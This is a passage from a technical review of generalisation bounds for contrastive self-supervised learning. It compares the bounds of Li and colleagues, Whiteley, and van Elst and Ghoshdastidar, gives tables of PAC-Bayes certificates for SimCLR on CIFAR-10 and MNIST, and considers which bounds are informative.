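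The constants make the newer bounds much less useful than their rates suggest. For features of length at most 1, the supervised 1/M term of Li and colleagues is 2t·exp(8/t)/M. At t = 1 this is 5,962/M, more than a thousand times the 5.1/M that follows from Whiteley's inequality. At t = 0.1 it is about 10³⁴/M. The 1/√N term also grows with the square root of the number of weights. With ten million weights and 50,000 examples, these two factors alone multiply to 14, while Li and colleagues' loss ranges only from −2 to 2. Whiteley acknowledges that his bound has the same problem. With ten million weights at t = 1, it would typically take hundreds of billions of examples to bring its complexity term below 1.

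### Retrieval is a different task

Li and colleagues measure retrieval by the probability that a relevant item ranks above an irrelevant one. They prove that this probability falls short of the best possible value by at most

√( (2/t)·excess loss ),

where the excess is measured against the best possible scoring function, and their loss includes an extra factor t. A contrastive loss that approaches its minimum therefore guarantees nearly optimal retrieval.

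In self-supervised image training, though, "relevant" means another view of the same photograph. The encoder that scatters photographs is almost perfect by this measure, yet it classifies no better than chance. The inequality is also loose. For this encoder with 50,000 photographs, 128 dimensions and t = 0.1, it limits the shortfall in a probability only to 1.7, when no such shortfall can exceed 1.

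Whiteley considers a search that picks one of M new items at random, with a higher probability for items more similar to the query. He shows that minimising InfoNCE brings this search closer to an ideal one, which weights each item by how likely it is to be a positive for the query. This result is also about retrieval, but his bound on the generalisation gap applies to the classification setting of Arora and colleagues as well.

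To test their theory, Li and colleagues trained CLIP models on 6, 10 and 14 million image–caption pairs, with M between 1% and 100% of the number of pairs. They measured retrieval and zero-shot classification, in which the model compares an image with written class names. Both improved as M grew, then levelled off when M was between √N and N, closer to N.

The experiment supports using many negatives, but it could hardly have found a levelling-off point near √N, because √N is about 2,450 for the smallest dataset and the smallest M tested was 60,000. Zero-shot accuracy also depends on the captions, so the results don't carry over directly to a linear probe on features trained from images alone.

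### Certificates for SimCLR

Van Elst and Ghoshdastidar calculate bounds for trained encoders. They use the PAC-Bayes approach, which gives a guarantee for a network whose weights are drawn at random from a distribution learned in training. The bound adds a penalty that grows with the distance between this distribution and a reference distribution, which must not depend on the data used to compute the bound.

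The reference distribution was trained on 80% of the images. Training then continued on all the images, and the certificate was computed on the 20% not used to train the reference. Because the reference was already well trained, the final distribution stayed close to it, so the penalty for moving away from it was small.

SimCLR adds a complication because each image in a batch also serves as a negative for the others, so their losses are not independent. One could treat each batch as a single observation, but with 10,000 CIFAR-10 images and batches of 250 this leaves only 40 observations. Van Elst and Ghoshdastidar offer two better methods:

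- The first limits how much the average loss can change when one image is replaced. Its penalty is proportional to 4/t + (m − 1)·log( (m − 1 + exp(2/t))/m ), where m is the batch size. For m = 250, this is 10 at t = 1 and 1,138 at t = 0.2.
- The second adds a safety margin to the sum over negatives, so that it is very likely to exceed its expected value. The proof can then compare the loss with an average of independent terms. This method works better at t = 0.5 and below.

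The table gives the lower of the two certificates, which hold with 96% confidence. The last column gives an adapted version of an earlier PAC-Bayes bound by Nozawa, Germain and Guedj (2020), which also allows for dependent samples.

| Dataset and temperature | Measured contrastive loss | Certificate | Best bound from whole batches | Earlier bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, t = 1 | 4.95 | 5.20 | 7.10 | 27.0 |
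| CIFAR-10, t = 0.7 | 4.64 | 5.33 | 7.56 | 30.1 |
| CIFAR-10, t = 0.5 | 4.26 | 5.49 | 7.96 | 33.3 |
| CIFAR-10, t = 0.2 | 2.71 | 6.22 | 9.45 | 48.5 |
| MNIST, t = 1 | 4.93 | 5.10 | 6.88 | 23.5 |
| MNIST, t = 0.7 | 4.66 | 5.09 | 6.85 | 20.4 |
| MNIST, t = 0.5 | 4.31 | 5.37 | 7.01 | 22.3 |
| MNIST, t = 0.2 | 2.86 | 6.01 | 7.62 | 35.1 |

These certificates are much better than the earlier bounds, but they should also be compared with the loss of an encoder that maps every input to the same point. For batches of 250, that loss is log 250, or 5.52, at every temperature. The certificates at t = 1 rule out such a collapse, the one for CIFAR-10 at t = 0.5 barely rules it out, and those at t = 0.2 do not.

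A fresh test set can give a slightly better bound than PAC-Bayes. If an encoder does not depend on the 10,000 test images and has a loss of 4.95 on them at t = 1, the first method's sensitivity limit certifies an expected loss of about 5.08. With PAC-Bayes, however, the images used to compute the bound can also be used for training.

Van Elst and Ghoshdastidar also certify an upper bound on how often a negative is more similar to the anchor than the positive is. On CIFAR-10 at t = 0.2, the measured rate was 2.0% and the certified bound was 9.3%. This bound stays much tighter at low temperatures, because replacing an image has a limited effect on the rate whatever the temperature. But ties don't count as errors, so a completely collapsed encoder has a rate of zero.

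### Certificates for the downstream loss

For classification, van Elst and Ghoshdastidar use their extension of the surrogate-gap bound. The following results are for a linear classifier on the output of the projection head, to which the bound applies:

| Dataset and temperature | Measured cross-entropy | Accuracy | Their bound | Original surrogate-gap bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, t = 0.7 | 1.84 | 57.1% | 4.03 | 4.03 |
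| CIFAR-10, t = 0.2 | 1.75 | 66.8% | 4.61 | 12.59 |
| MNIST, t = 1 | 1.55 | 88.7% | 3.02 | 3.02 |
| MNIST, t = 0.7 | 1.53 | 90.6% | 3.76 | 3.76 |
| MNIST, t = 0.5 | 1.51 | 94.3% | 4.81 | 5.01 |
| MNIST, t = 0.2 | 1.52 | 94.2% | 4.60 | 12.55 |

Every bound is above 2.30, the loss from guessing, even at t = 0.2, where the extension is far below the original.

The true gap may be even larger. On MNIST features taken before the projection head, the reported cross-entropy is about 1.48 at 97.8% accuracy, close to 1.46, the minimum for ten classes if all scores must lie between 0 and 1. The best linear probe's scores are not restricted this way, so it would normally reach a much lower loss at this accuracy.

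### Which bounds are informative

Even for an ideal encoder, the surrogate-gap bound is only slightly below the loss from guessing. With classes in a simplex, t = 1 and unlimited negatives, the bound is 2.24 for ten classes, compared with 2.30 for guessing, and 6.78 for a thousand classes, compared with 6.91.

Combining the exact correction for real views, (V − L_align/2)/t, with Whiteley's 1/M term gives a better bound. For ten perpendicular classes at t = 1 and M = 256, it puts the cross-entropy at no more than 1.48, close to the true value of 1.46. This is still too high to limit the error rate, because only a cross-entropy below 0.693 guarantees an error rate below 100%. For the mean classifier with weights mu_k/t to get below 0.693, t must be below 0.51 with ten classes and below 0.145 with a thousand.

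At such temperatures, the sampling error becomes the obstacle to a useful bound. For ten ideal classes and 65,536 negatives, the bound is tightest at a temperature just below 0.4, where it guarantees an error rate of at most about 67%. For a thousand classes, the 1/M term is still above a million at t = 0.145. One could estimate the sampling error from held-out features instead of assuming the worst case, but computing V would still require labels. Huang and colleagues' nearest-centre theorem bounds the error rate without involving M or t, but its threshold excludes most realistic encoders.

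The surrogate-gap bound can at most rank encoders. When M, t and the classes stay the same, its additional terms are identical for every encoder, so it ranks them by contrastive loss alone. That may be useful for comparing stages of one training run, but it can fail between architectures, as it did in the 50-coordinate experiment of Saunshi and colleagues. The bounds also fail to rank encoders trained at different temperatures. On MNIST, the encoder with the lowest downstream bound has the lowest accuracy.
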